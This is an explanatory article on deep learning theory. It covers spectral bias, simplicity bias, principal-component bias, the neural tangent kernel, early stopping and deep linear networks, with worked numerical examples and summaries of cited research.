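# Spectral bias, simplicity bias and data covariance in neural networks

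## What are spectral bias, simplicity bias and data covariance?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the search for good values of these parameters, usually by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers, called labels, on a set of training examples, and each step of gradient descent moves the parameters a little way down the slope of the loss. The training error is the error on those examples, and the test error is the error on new examples from the same source. A network generalises well if its test error is low too.

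Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples, often far more. Such a network can fit its training set in many ways, and the different fits give different predictions on inputs outside it. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. The networks still reached zero training loss with the same training settings. Their test error stayed high because random labels contain nothing to learn, yet the same networks do well on new photographs after training on the true labels. These results are awkward for the classical explanation, which is that a model generalises because it can fit only a small class of functions. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, a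 class that small could not have fitted the random labels.

When many fits have zero training error, something else must determine which one training finds. A model with two weights shows one possible factor, the relative size of the inputs. Let the model output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and give it one training example, $x = (3, 0.5)$, with the label 1. The weights $(1/3, 0)$ fit it exactly, as do $(0, 2)$ and infinitely many others. Gradient descent from zero can only move the weights along the direction of the example, and it stops at about $(0.32, 0.05)$. Although either input alone could fit the label, the first supplies 97% of the output because it is larger.

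The same thing happens in larger linear models. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains that gradient descent starting from zero reaches the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which favours features with large values because they need only small weights. Its example is a curve built from Legendre polynomials, a standard family that starts with a constant and a straight line and gets wigglier as the degree rises. In the usual scaling, the wigglier polynomials also take smaller values, so gradient descent fits as much of the data as it can with low degrees and uses high degrees sparingly, to fit the noise.

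### Covariance, principal components and whitening

Take a bell-shaped cloud of points in the plane, centred on zero, with variance 9 in the horizontal direction and 0.25 in the vertical, so that the typical spread is 3 one way and 0.5 the other. The covariance matrix Σ holds the variances on its diagonal. Off the diagonal it holds the covariances, which measure how far two coordinates rise and fall together:

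$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the cloud is rotated by 45 degrees, its shape stays the same, but each coordinate now has variance 4.625 and the covariance between them is 4.375. The principal components are the eigenvectors of Σ. They are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, here the long and short axes of the cloud. The eigenvalues are the variances along these axes, which are still 9 and 0.25, so the short axis is a low-variance direction.

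Data of this kind are anisotropic. In isotropic data, the variance is the same in every direction. Whitening makes anisotropic data isotropic by dividing each point's coordinate along each principal component by the standard deviation along that component, here 3 and 0.5. This step is reversible, so it loses no information, and it leaves the labels unchanged, but it changes the solution that gradient descent finds. The training example $(3, 0.5)$ becomes $(1, 1)$, and the two inputs now contribute equally to the fit.

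### Kernels and the neural tangent kernel

Kernels extend the idea of covariance from straight directions to the curved functions that networks learn. A kernel is a function $K(x, x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are, and so determines how a label seen at one affects the prediction at the other. The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\delta)$, is near 1 for close inputs and near 0 for distant ones, and δ sets what counts as close. The linear kernel is the inner product $x \cdot x'$.

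An eigenfunction of a kernel is a pattern φ over the inputs that the kernel only rescales. Average the pattern over the $N$ data points, weighting each by its similarity to $x$, and the same pattern comes back times a number λ, its eigenvalue:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K(x, x_i)\,\varphi(x_i) = \lambda\,\varphi(x)$$

For the linear kernel on the cloud above, the eigenfunctions are the positions along the long and short axes, which are again the principal components, and their eigenvalues are 9 and 0.25. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) note in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* that the eigenfunctions of the Gaussian kernel resemble sine waves. Faster waves have smaller eigenvalues.

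A network has a kernel of its own, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. Write $f(x)$ for the network's output and $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ for its gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each parameter. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two such lists:

$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

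The NTK measures how much the output at $x$ changes when a training step corrects the output at $x'$. If the NTK stays fixed and the loss is the squared error, the part of the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$ over training time $t$, so a part with eigenvalue zero never shrinks. Jacot and colleagues estimated the three largest eigenvalues for a very wide network on 512 MNIST handwritten digits as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenfunction is nearly constant, so this network would learn the average answer about forty times faster than the part along the second eigenfunction.

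The NTK of a linear model stays fixed during training because it is just $x \cdot x'$. In other networks the gradients depend on the parameters, so the kernel starts out random and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that both the randomness and the change vanish as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, under a particular scaling of the weights. They also checked finite networks. After 200 steps, the kernel of a network 500 neurons wide had visibly grown, while the kernel of one 10,000 neurons wide had hardly moved. Training with an almost fixed NTK is called the kernel regime, or "lazy" training. In feature learning, or "rich" training, the network's internal features change substantially, and so does the NTK. According to Lavie and colleagues, which of the two occurs depends on how width, learning rate and the scale of the initial weights relate, not on width alone.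 They also report that a network whose kernel adapts to the target can need many fewer training examples if the initial kernel suited the task badly.

Much of the theory concerns the kernel regime because the mathematics there is solvable. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists kernel methods and deep linear networks (stacks of layers with no nonlinearity between them) among the settings where simple mathematics captures learning completely. But a frozen kernel leaves out the way practical networks reorganise their features, a limitation that *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) stresses. The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) conclude that the kernel limit "cannot be the crux of deep learning". Theorems proved in the kernel regime are therefore only hypotheses about real networks, though they hold exactly for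 idealised ones. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) analyses how features evolve in this regime and doubts that "lazy" is the right word for it. Jacot and colleagues had already remarked that each neuron's activity changes by a vanishing amount, while the neurons collectively change enough for the lower layers to learn.

### Three biases

**Spectral bias** is the tendency of networks in training to fit the slowly varying parts of a target function before the rapidly varying parts. Rahaman and colleagues gave it this name, and it is also commonly called the frequency principle. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained on the target $\sin(x) + \sin(2x)$. Early in training, the network's output is close to $\sin(x)$, and it fits $\sin(2x)$ later. The input is a single number, so the data vary in only one direction and their covariance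 cannot explain the order. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) states the claim more generally, by expanding the remaining error in eigenfunctions and requiring the low-frequency coefficients to shrink faster.

**Principal-component bias** is the tendency of gradient descent to learn faster along high-variance directions of the inputs. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021) coined the term in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*. For example, suppose a linear model is trained on the original, unrotated cloud to predict $x_1 + x_2$. The two terms are equally smooth and equally simple, but by the time the error in the first weight has fallen by 99%, the error in the second has fallen by only 12%. Whitening the inputs would make the two weights converge at the same rate.

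**Simplicity bias** is the tendency to rely on simple features or functions when more complex ones would fit the training data as well. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) complain that "simple" is usually left vague. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary (the border between the regions a classifier assigns to different classes) needs to classify as well as the feature allows. In one of their datasets, the two classes lie on either side of a gap along one coordinate, so one straight piece separates them. Along another coordinate, the classes alternate in five slabs, so separating them takes four pieces. Either coordinate alone predicts the label perfectly, but the trained networks used only the first. Rescaling the coordinates to equal variance would not change these counts,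 so this measure of simplicity does not depend on variance.

Their example is a classifier that distinguishes white swans from bears. A nearly linear rule based on colour classifies most cases correctly but fails on polar bears, while a more complicated rule based on shape would get almost everything right. Other authors measure complexity differently. The word "feature" also lacks a general, rigorous definition, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, and they supply one for networks with a single hidden layer.

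The biases also depend on different things. Hacohen and Weinshall stress that principal-component bias follows from Σ alone and doesn't involve the labels, whereas spectral bias concerns the function to be learned. Shuffling a dataset's labels leaves Σ unchanged but makes the target far more jagged. Simplicity bias, in the sense of Shah and colleagues, concerns competing features that would each be enough to solve the task, whereas spectral bias concerns the parts of one target, all of which the network may eventually fit. The claims can still overlap. Hacohen and Weinshall show that principal-component bias implies spectral bias in an infinitely wide deep linear network, where the NTK reduces to the covariance of the inputs, up to a constant.

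### Function frequency and image frequency

"Frequency" has two meanings in this literature. Image frequency is how quickly brightness changes from pixel to neighbouring pixel within one image. A blank grey square has only the lowest image frequency, and a sharp edge adds high ones. Function frequency, which is the kind spectral bias refers to, is how rapidly the network's output changes as its input changes. Xu and colleagues call it response frequency and connect high values of it with adversarial examples, where a tiny alteration of the pixels changes the network's answer.

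Image frequency can be high while function frequency is low, and vice versa. A model that measures how strongly a picture matches a fine checkerboard responds to very high image frequencies, but it has a low function frequency because it is a linear function of the pixels. A model that computes the average brightness and flips its answer at every small increase responds to low image frequencies but has a high function frequency. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, make the two easy to confuse because their filters shape the frequencies of the image, not those of the model function, as Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) note in *Spectral methods*.

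The two interact. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) added a wave-shaped disturbance to the labels of CIFAR-10. They separately controlled how fast the wave oscillated (function frequency) and along which pattern of pixels it ran (image frequency). When function frequency was held constant, networks learned the disturbance most readily along patterns of low, but not zero, image frequency. Covariance may explain this, because coarse patterns in natural photographs have larger amplitudes than fine ones, so low image frequencies are roughly the high-variance directions of the data. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also consider the convolutional architecture as a possible cause, and do not settle the question.

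### Learned first, learned from few examples, learned at all

Spectral bias and principal-component bias, as defined above, are claims about which part of the target the network fits earliest. How many examples a part requires is a separate question, and longer training does not answer it. Suppose the inputs are the ten points 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. The waves $\sin(2\pi x)$ and $\sin(22\pi x)$ are equal at all ten points, so no amount of training on them can show which wave produced the labels. A network biased toward slow functions will settle near the slow wave, even if the fast one produced the labels. A hundred evenly spaced points would distinguish the two. In the kernel regime, the same eigenvalues govern both training time and the number of examples needed, so a pattern with a large eigenvalue is learned quickly and from few examples. This is probably why authors so easily switch between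 the two questions.

A network may also never learn a pattern, for several reasons. A linear model on the two-dimensional cloud will not learn the product $x_1x_2$ from any number of examples, because that pattern has eigenvalue zero under its kernel. The networks of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues had not fitted label disturbances of very high function frequency after 250 passes through the data, though 250 passes may simply have been too few. The networks of Shah and colleagues can represent the slab feature and learn it readily when no simpler feature competes with it, but once the simple coordinate has brought the training error to zero, little is left in the loss to push them towards the slabs.

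## Why does gradient descent learn high-variance directions first?

In linear regression, principal-component bias takes only a few lines of algebra to derive. Let a model with weights $w$ output $w \cdot x$, and suppose that the labels come from some true weights $w^*$, so that $y = w^* \cdot x$. For $n$ training inputs centred on zero, the squared-error loss is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

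Write $e = w - w^*$ for the weight error. The output error on example $x_i$ is then $e \cdot x_i$, and the gradient multiplies it by $x_i$ once more:

$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\,(x_i \cdot e) = \Sigma e$$

The covariance appears because each input enters the gradient twice. A weight error along some direction changes the output in proportion to the input's coordinate along that direction, and gradient descent multiplies the output error by the same coordinate to correct the weight. The average correction is therefore proportional to the average squared coordinate, which is the variance along that direction.

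If the steps are very small, training approximates a continuous process called gradient flow, in which $de/dt = -\Sigma e$. Along a principal component, Σ only multiplies by the variance λ, so each component has an equation of its own:

$$\frac{de_i}{dt} = -\lambda_i e_i, \qquad e_i(t) = e_i(0)\,e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

The labels determine where the weights end up but don't affect these rates. If the labels contain noise, the same equations hold with the least-squares fit in place of $w^*$.

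For two components with variances $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, a weight error falls to 1% of its starting value when $\lambda t = \ln 100 \approx 4.6$. This takes about 4.6 units of time along the first component and 460 along the second.

A larger step size looks like an obvious remedy, but the largest variance rules it out. Each step of size η multiplies the weight error along a component by $1 - \eta\lambda$. A step of 100 would remove the second weight error at once, and would multiply the first by −99. Any step above $2/\lambda_{\max}$, here 2, makes the error along the top component grow. Even at 1.9, the second weight needs 241 steps to come within 1%. Rescaling all the inputs together doesn't help either, because the permitted step shrinks to match and only the ratio of the variances counts. (Optimisers such as Muon, which rescale the update itself, change the order.)

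The training loss barely reflects this delay. It equals $\tfrac12\sum_i \lambda_i e_i^2$, so an error in the second weight adds a hundredth as much as an equal error in the first. If both weight errors start at 1, the loss has fallen by 99% at time 4.6, when the second weight has moved less than 5% of the way to its optimum. The remaining error adds little to the loss on new inputs as long as they also vary little along that direction.

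### Early stopping as a filter

When gradient flow starts from zero weights, the weight along a component with variance λ reaches a fraction $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$ of its least-squares value by time $t$. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared this fraction with the one for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Principal component regression drops every component whose variance is below a threshold and fits the rest by least squares. The table gives the share of the least-squares weight that each method keeps when training stops at $t = 10$ and the other two methods use matching settings.

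| Variance λ | Early stopping, $t = 10$ | Ridge, penalty 0.1 | Principal component regression, threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 26% | 23% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9% | 0% |

Stopping at time $t$ is therefore much like discarding the components with variance below about $1/t$, but with a gradual cut-off. *Highly Adaptive Principal Component Regression* (2026) adds up these shares to get an effective number of components, which is about 2.3 for the four in the table.

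Discarding components can help because the labels are noisy. Ali and colleagues give the expected squared error of each weight, for noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the labels:

$$(w_i^*)^2\, e^{-2\lambda_i t} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\frac{(1-e^{-\lambda_i t})^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The first term is the error from signal that training has not yet fitted, and the second is the error from noise that it has fitted. Suppose the true weight is 1, the noise variance is 1 and there are 100 examples. For the component with variance 0.01, training to the end gives an expected squared error of 1, the same as leaving the weight at zero. Stopping at $t \approx 69$, when the weight is halfway to the least-squares fit, gives 0.5. With 10,000 examples, training to the end would reduce the error to 0.01, while stopping at $t \approx 69$ would leave it at about 0.25.

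The best stopping time has no simple formula. Ali and colleagues found it difficult to derive, and *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (2026), which extends the analysis to infinitely many features, leaves stopping rules to future work. In practice, people stop when the error on held-out data is lowest. Ali and colleagues did prove that, for any inputs, the expected squared error of the weights under gradient flow at time $t$ is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty $1/t$.

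Early stopping's gradual cut-off adds error when there are many small components, because it fits a little noise along each one. Principal component regression avoids this by dropping every component below a threshold. Kim, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Principal Component Regression Dominates All Monotone Spectral Filters for Linear Regression*, proved that with a well-chosen threshold it is never worse than early stopping by more than a constant factor, provided the signal is not too strong relative to the noise. On some problems it is better by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of examples.

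### Deep linear networks

Stacking linear layers doesn't enlarge the set of functions a model can compute, since the product of two weight matrices is another matrix. But it changes how the model learns, because each layer's gradient includes the other layers' weights as factors. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solved the resulting equations for whitened inputs, where a one-layer model would learn every direction at the same speed.

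Their solution starts from the input-output correlation matrix, the average of $y x^\top$ over the training set. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each of which pairs one direction of the inputs with one pattern of the outputs and has a strength $s$, its singular value. Suppose that a two-layer network starts from small weights that do not mix the modes. If $a$ is the strength with which the network currently reproduces a mode, then in suitable units of time

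$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a)$$

Because the right side of the equation has $a$ as a factor, a mode that starts near zero barely grows at first, then rises steeply and levels off at $s$. This takes time roughly proportional to $1/s$. From a start of 0.001, a mode of strength 1 is half learned at time 3.5 and a mode of strength 0.1 at time 23. The training loss falls in stages, with plateaus between them. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a network with a smooth nonlinearity, though they expected the match to depend on the problem.

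The correlation combines the variance of an input direction with the strength of its effect on the output. For a mode that lies along a principal component with variance λ, $s$ is λ times the true weight. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, set out the solutions for one and two layers together. With the one-layer weight $b$ starting at zero and the two-layer weight $a$ at a small value $a_0$, they are

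$$b(t) = \frac{s}{\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s/\lambda}{1 + \left(\frac{s}{\lambda a_0} - 1\right)e^{-2st}}$$

Both models end at the correct weight, $s/\lambda$, but the exponent contains the variance in the one-layer model and the correlation in the two-layer network, so they can learn directions in opposite orders. Suppose one output depends only on a direction with variance 1, with a true weight of 0.1, and another output depends only on a direction with variance 0.25, with a true weight of 2. The one-layer model learns the first direction four times faster. In the two-layer network, the correlations are 0.1 and 0.5, so it learns the second direction about five times faster.

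These formulas hold only if the modes' input directions are principal components of the data. Saxe and colleagues reported that this is roughly true of MNIST. Hacohen and Weinshall object that the assumption ties the covariance to the labels and that most datasets do not satisfy it.

### Wide networks follow the covariance

Hacohen and Weinshall proved that depth need not change the order at all. Their theorem concerns a linear network of $L$ layers whose hidden layers are very wide and whose random initial weights have roughly the size that practitioners use. Let $w_j$ be the column of the overall weight matrix that multiplies the $j$-th principal component. Early in training, after $t$ steps, it is approximately

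$$w_j(t) \approx (1 - \eta L \lambda_j)^t\, w_j(0) + \left[1 - (1 - \eta L \lambda_j)^t\right] w_j^{*}$$

where the step size η absorbs the number of examples. This is the one-layer result with the learning rate multiplied by $L$. The proof follows the matrices through which the gradient passes on its way to each layer, which are products of the other layers' weights. In a network that starts from tiny weights, these products are nearly zero until some mode has grown, and the correlation decides which mode grows first. In a wide network with ordinary weights they start close to the identity matrix and stay there for a while, so the gradient arrives unchanged and the variances alone set the pace.

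The approximation eventually fails in any network of finite width. In simulations of five-layer networks 1,024 neurons wide, some of the matrices drifted from the identity shortly before test accuracy peaked. A second theorem covers this later period, when the variance still affects the rate for each column, but in a more complicated way. A third theorem extends the one-layer rule to the start of training in a two-layer network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. It assumes that the data are symmetric and that only the first layer is trained.

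The formula also implies that networks with different random initializations should agree first along high-variance directions, because the effect of the initial weight $w_j(0)$ fades fastest there. Hacohen and Weinshall observed this in ten linear networks trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. After they whitened the images, the networks converged at the same rate in every direction.

Nonlinear networks have no single weight per component, so the evidence that they learn high-variance directions first is less direct. Hacohen and Weinshall trained 100 small convolutional networks to classify five kinds of small mammal and, during training, tested them on images reduced to their leading principal components. With 1 or 10 components, accuracy peaked after a few passes through the data and then declined, but with 100 or 1,000 it kept rising for longer. The networks apparently relied on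 high-variance components early and on lower-variance ones later.

### The order in which networks learn examples

Convolutional networks with different architectures and random starts tend to learn the same images early and the same images late. Hacohen and Weinshall tested whether principal-component bias explains this. They scored each image by how often an ensemble of networks classified it correctly over the course of training, so images learned early score high. The scores from linear and convolutional networks had a correlation of 0.85. The scores from 100 convolutional networks also had a correlation of −0.93 with the number of principal components a linear classifier needs to get each image right. Networks therefore tend to learn first the images that can be classified from the top components alone.

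Correlations this high could still have a common cause, such as some images being easy for any method. Whitening the data is a stronger test because it removes the differences in variance but keeps the labels. In linear networks, whitening removed most of the similarity in the order in which separately trained groups learned the images. In VGG-19, a standard convolutional network, it had much less effect across CIFAR-10 as a whole, but it cut the similarity by about half among the fifth of images learned fastest. Principal-component bias thus explains nearly all of the learning order in linear networks and a good part of the early order in convolutional ones.

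Spectral bias is the obvious candidate to explain the rest. Hacohen and Weinshall separated the two biases by suppressing each in turn. A linear network cannot represent rapidly varying functions, so spectral bias should have little effect on it, yet its learning order was highly consistent. Whitening the data removes principal-component bias, but the convolutional networks still kept much of their learning order. So neither bias reduces to the other.

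Hacohen and Weinshall also tried to measure spectral bias directly, by counting how many of an image's nearest neighbours belong to its own class. If an image is surrounded by other classes, the decision boundary has to bend sharply around it, which requires high function frequencies. When neighbours were found by comparing raw pixels, this count had a correlation of 0.46 with the learning score on the small mammals and almost none on a 20-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When they were found using the last hidden layer of the trained network, the correlation on the small mammals was 0.85. But training has already moved images of the same class together in that layer, and may well have done so most thoroughly for the images learned early, so the 0.85 is weak evidence about what determined the order of learning. Hacohen and Weinshall suggest that the covariance dominates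 early and spectral bias perhaps later. Their experiments don't establish whether spectral bias dominates later, and the neighbour count is only a proxy for function frequency.

The bias also explains why networks fit random labels more slowly than real ones. The classes in natural photographs differ along the top components, but shuffled labels are unrelated to those components, so a network also needs the small components to fit them. Hacohen and Weinshall found that linear networks learned shuffled labels more slowly than real ones on ordinary images, but at the same speed on whitened images. For convolutional networks, they built datasets whose labels depended only on the first 10, 50 or 500 components. The networks learned faster when the labels depended on fewer components, and whether the labels had started out real or shuffled made little difference.

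In another test, they amplified either the largest or the smallest 1.5% of the components in CIFAR-10 tenfold. Early stopping helped more when they amplified the smallest, as expected if those components are mostly noise. High variance doesn't guarantee that a component is useful, though. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) uses coloured handwritten digits whose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. The two largest components mostly encode colour, and networks learn colour before the shape of the digit.

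### Two phases on spiked data

Saxe analysed small initial weights with equal variances, while Hacohen and Weinshall analysed ordinary initial weights with unequal variances. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) combines small weights with unequal variances, and finds that the correlation and the covariance govern different stages of training. The inputs have a spiked covariance, which in the simplest units means that the variance is $1 + \rho$ along one direction μ and 1 along all others. The labels are $y = \beta \cdot x$, where β has length 1, and the alignment $A = \mu \cdot \beta$ measures how far the target lies along the spike.

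When the weights are tiny, the network's output is nearly zero and the gradient depends only on the correlation between inputs and labels, which is $\Sigma\beta$. The spike stretches this vector towards μ. With $\rho = 20$ and $A = 0.3$, the values in one of the paper's simulations, the target has a component of 0.3 along the spike and 0.95 at right angles to it. In the correlation, the component along the spike is 6.3 and the other is still 0.95. In the first phase, the overall weights stay near zero for a while, then grow rapidly in the direction of the correlation and level off. By the paper's formulas, the weight along the spike is then about 0.31, close to its target of 0.3, but the weight at right angles is about 0.05 instead of 0.95. The training loss has fallen by roughly 70% at this point.

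In the second phase, the weights turn towards the target. The speed now depends on the variance along the direction that is still missing, which is about 1.4 here, compared with 21 along the spike, so a slow decline follows the steep drop. The second phase does not occur if there is no spike, or if the target lies exactly along the spike or at right angles to it, because the correlation then already points at the target.

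Watanabe and colleagues also derived the error on new inputs for a fully trained network with fewer examples than input dimensions. If γ is the number of dimensions per example, the expected squared error approaches

$$\frac{\gamma - 1}{\gamma}\left[(1 - A^2) + \frac{\gamma^2 (1+\rho)}{(\gamma+\rho)^2}\,A^2\right]$$

as both numbers grow. With three dimensions per example and no spike, the error is 67% of the variance of the labels. A spike of $\rho = 20$ at right angles to the target leaves it at 67%. At an alignment of 0.5 the error drops to 9% of the label variance, and at full alignment to 1%. Part of this improvement comes from the yardstick, because an aligned spike also makes the labels vary more. In absolute terms, full alignment cuts the error from 0.67 to 0.24.

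Simulations with 3,000 input dimensions closely matched the error formula. But the formula assumes too few examples to determine the weights, whereas the analysis of the learning phases assumes unlimited data. The formula also describes only the end of training, so it doesn't show how much stopping after the first phase would increase the error. The labels are free of noise, which removes the main reason to stop early.

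### Low-dimensional training trajectories

A single spike is a simplification, since the variances of real data usually fall off over many orders of magnitude. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, found this pattern in photographs, language-model representations of text and recordings of birds. They used it to explain why networks with very different architectures and training methods pass through similar sets of predictions as they learn. On CIFAR-10, two dimensions captured 71% of the distances between the predictions of many such networks at different points in training, and 50 dimensions captured 98%, although the networks had between 0.6 million and 50 million weights.

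Mao and colleagues analysed linear regression with variances that shrink by a constant factor from one component to the next, $\lambda_i = e^{-(i-1)c}$. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, only the components with variance above roughly $1/(2\eta T)$ have changed much, and there are about $\ln(2\eta T)/c$ of them. With $c = 0.5$ and $\eta = 1$, that is about 15 components after 1,000 steps, and doubling the training time adds only one or two more. All runs therefore move along the same few directions, however many weights the model has.

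The initial weights also matter, because each run starts with its own random errors along the slow components and keeps them for a long time. If the initial weights are large compared with the target weights, these errors spread the runs over many more dimensions. The calculation is exact only for linear models and fixed kernels. For deep networks, the support is empirical. Linear classifiers trained on raw pixels fit CIFAR-10 much less well than deep networks do, but their predictions follow a similar path.

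## Why do networks fit low-frequency functions first?

Networks with a single input learn the parts of a target in a consistent order, even though principal-component bias cannot affect them. Rahaman and colleagues trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 neurons on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves, which complete 5, 10, 15, ..., 50 cycles between 0 and 1. During training, they measured each wave's amplitude in the network's output as a fraction of its amplitude in the target. The network learned the 5-cycle wave first, then the others in order of increasing frequency. Xu and colleagues independently made the same observation in 2018.

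The waves in this experiment all had amplitude 1. In a second version, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The squared error grows with the square of the amplitude, so the fastest wave now contributed a hundred times as much to the initial loss as the slowest. The network still learned the slowest wave first, so it was not just removing the largest errors first.

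Rahaman and colleagues also added random noise to the parameters of trained networks. The noise weakened the high-frequency components of the output much more than the low-frequency ones. They infer that a high-frequency component requires a precise match between many parameters, so only a small region of parameter space can produce it.

Images have too many pixels for a direct measurement of a network's frequency content. For MNIST digits, Rahaman and colleagues therefore added a wave, $\sin(k\|x\|)$, to the labels, where $\|x\|$ is the length of the image's pixel vector, and tracked the error against the clean labels on held-out images. The networks fitted a low-frequency wave along with the digits, which raised the held-out error. With a high-frequency wave, the held-out error first fell as the network learned the digits, then rose as it began to fit the wave. The lowest error it reached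 hardly depended on the high-frequency wave's amplitude. Early stopping can therefore protect a network from high-frequency label noise, but not from low-frequency label noise.

Rahaman and colleagues base their explanation on the shape of ReLU networks. The output of such a network consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and its content at frequency $k$ falls off as a power of $k$, multiplied by a factor that can grow with the steepest slope. That slope cannot exceed the product of the sizes of the weight matrices, which grow only gradually during training. In the experiments, the weights grew as the networks fitted higher frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues also derive a limit on how quickly the content at each frequency can change during training, which is lower for higher frequencies. Both results are upper limits, so they are consistent with networks fitting low frequencies first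 but do not predict how fast networks fit each frequency.

### Frequency along a curve

Whether a target counts as fast or slow depends on the coordinates that the network receives. To show this, Rahaman and colleagues placed the inputs on a flower-shaped curve in the plane. A position $z$ between 0 and 1 corresponds to the point

$$\gamma_L(z) = \left(1 + \tfrac12 \sin 2\pi L z\right)(\cos 2\pi z,\ \sin 2\pi z)$$

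which traces a circle if $L = 0$ and a flower with $L$ petals otherwise. The target was a sum of waves with 20 to 200 cycles around the curve, but the network saw only the two coordinates of each point. On the circle it showed the usual bias. As the number of petals grew, the bias weakened and the task became easier. The same happened in a classification task, where the label depended on the height of a single wave.

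Multiplying out the first coordinate shows why:

$$\cos 2\pi z + \tfrac14 \sin 2\pi(L+1)z + \tfrac14 \sin 2\pi(L-1)z$$

With 20 petals, the horizontal position of a point already contains waves of 19 and 21 cycles. A network can produce these waves with a linear function of its inputs, the slowest kind of function apart from a constant. Real data often lie on or near a curved surface, called a data manifold, inside a much larger input space. A function can change quickly along this surface while changing slowly in the surrounding space, and spectral bias concerns how quickly it changes in the surrounding space.

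### The kernel account of learning speed

The NTK gives actual speeds instead of upper limits. Let $r(x)$ be the error in the network's output at any input $x$, whether or not $x$ is in the training set. Bowman and Montúfar, in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, start from the equation for gradient flow on the squared error:

$$\frac{d\,r(x)}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x, x_i)\, r(x_i)$$

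Each training example shifts the output at $x$ in proportion to its own error and its similarity to $x$. Suppose the network is so wide that the similarity kernel $K$ stays fixed during training, and there are so many examples that an average over them equals an average over all possible inputs. An error proportional to an eigenfunction of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ then changes at a rate of $-\lambda$ times itself, so it decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$.

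Slow patterns usually have larger eigenvalues because a kernel averages over neighbours. Around most points, a slow pattern has the same sign throughout the neighbourhood, so the contributions add up. A fast pattern changes sign within the neighbourhood, so its contributions cancel. For example, the Gaussian kernel with $\delta = 0.001$ averages over a distance of roughly 0.03. Its eigenvalue for a wave with one cycle per unit length is 98% of its eigenvalue for a constant pattern. This falls to 14% for ten cycles and 0.04% for twenty.

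Bowman and Montúfar proved that a network with finite width and a finite training set stays close to the idealised equation for a limited time, on all inputs and not just the training examples. To maintain the same accuracy for longer, the number of examples must grow roughly as the square of the training time, and the width roughly as the fourth power of that time. Their theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks (in which layers add to their input instead of replacing it), but it requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. It describes the start of training, when the patterns with the largest eigenvalues dominate. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks they examined had a few large eigenvalues and many small ones.

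The theorem leaves open which patterns have the large eigenvalues. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, worked this out for a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. The eigenfunctions are then spherical harmonics, which are the sphere's counterpart of sine waves. The harmonic of degree 0 is constant, those of degree 1 are linear functions of the coordinates, and higher degrees oscillate faster. On a sphere with $d$ dimensions, Cao and colleagues proved that the eigenvalue for an even degree $k$ is at least of the order of

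$$k^{-(d+1)} \ \text{ if } k \gg d, \qquad d^{-(k-1)} \ \text{ if } d \gg k$$

With $d = 100$, the bounds are about $10^{-2}$ for degree 2 and $10^{-6}$ for degree 4. If they are close to the true values, degree 4 takes ten thousand times as long to fit as degree 2.

Learning high degrees also takes more data, because the number of independent harmonics below degree $k$ grows at least as fast as $d^{k-1}$, and a training set cannot determine more independent patterns than it has examples. Cao and colleagues showed that a network too narrow to fit the whole training set can still learn the low degrees.

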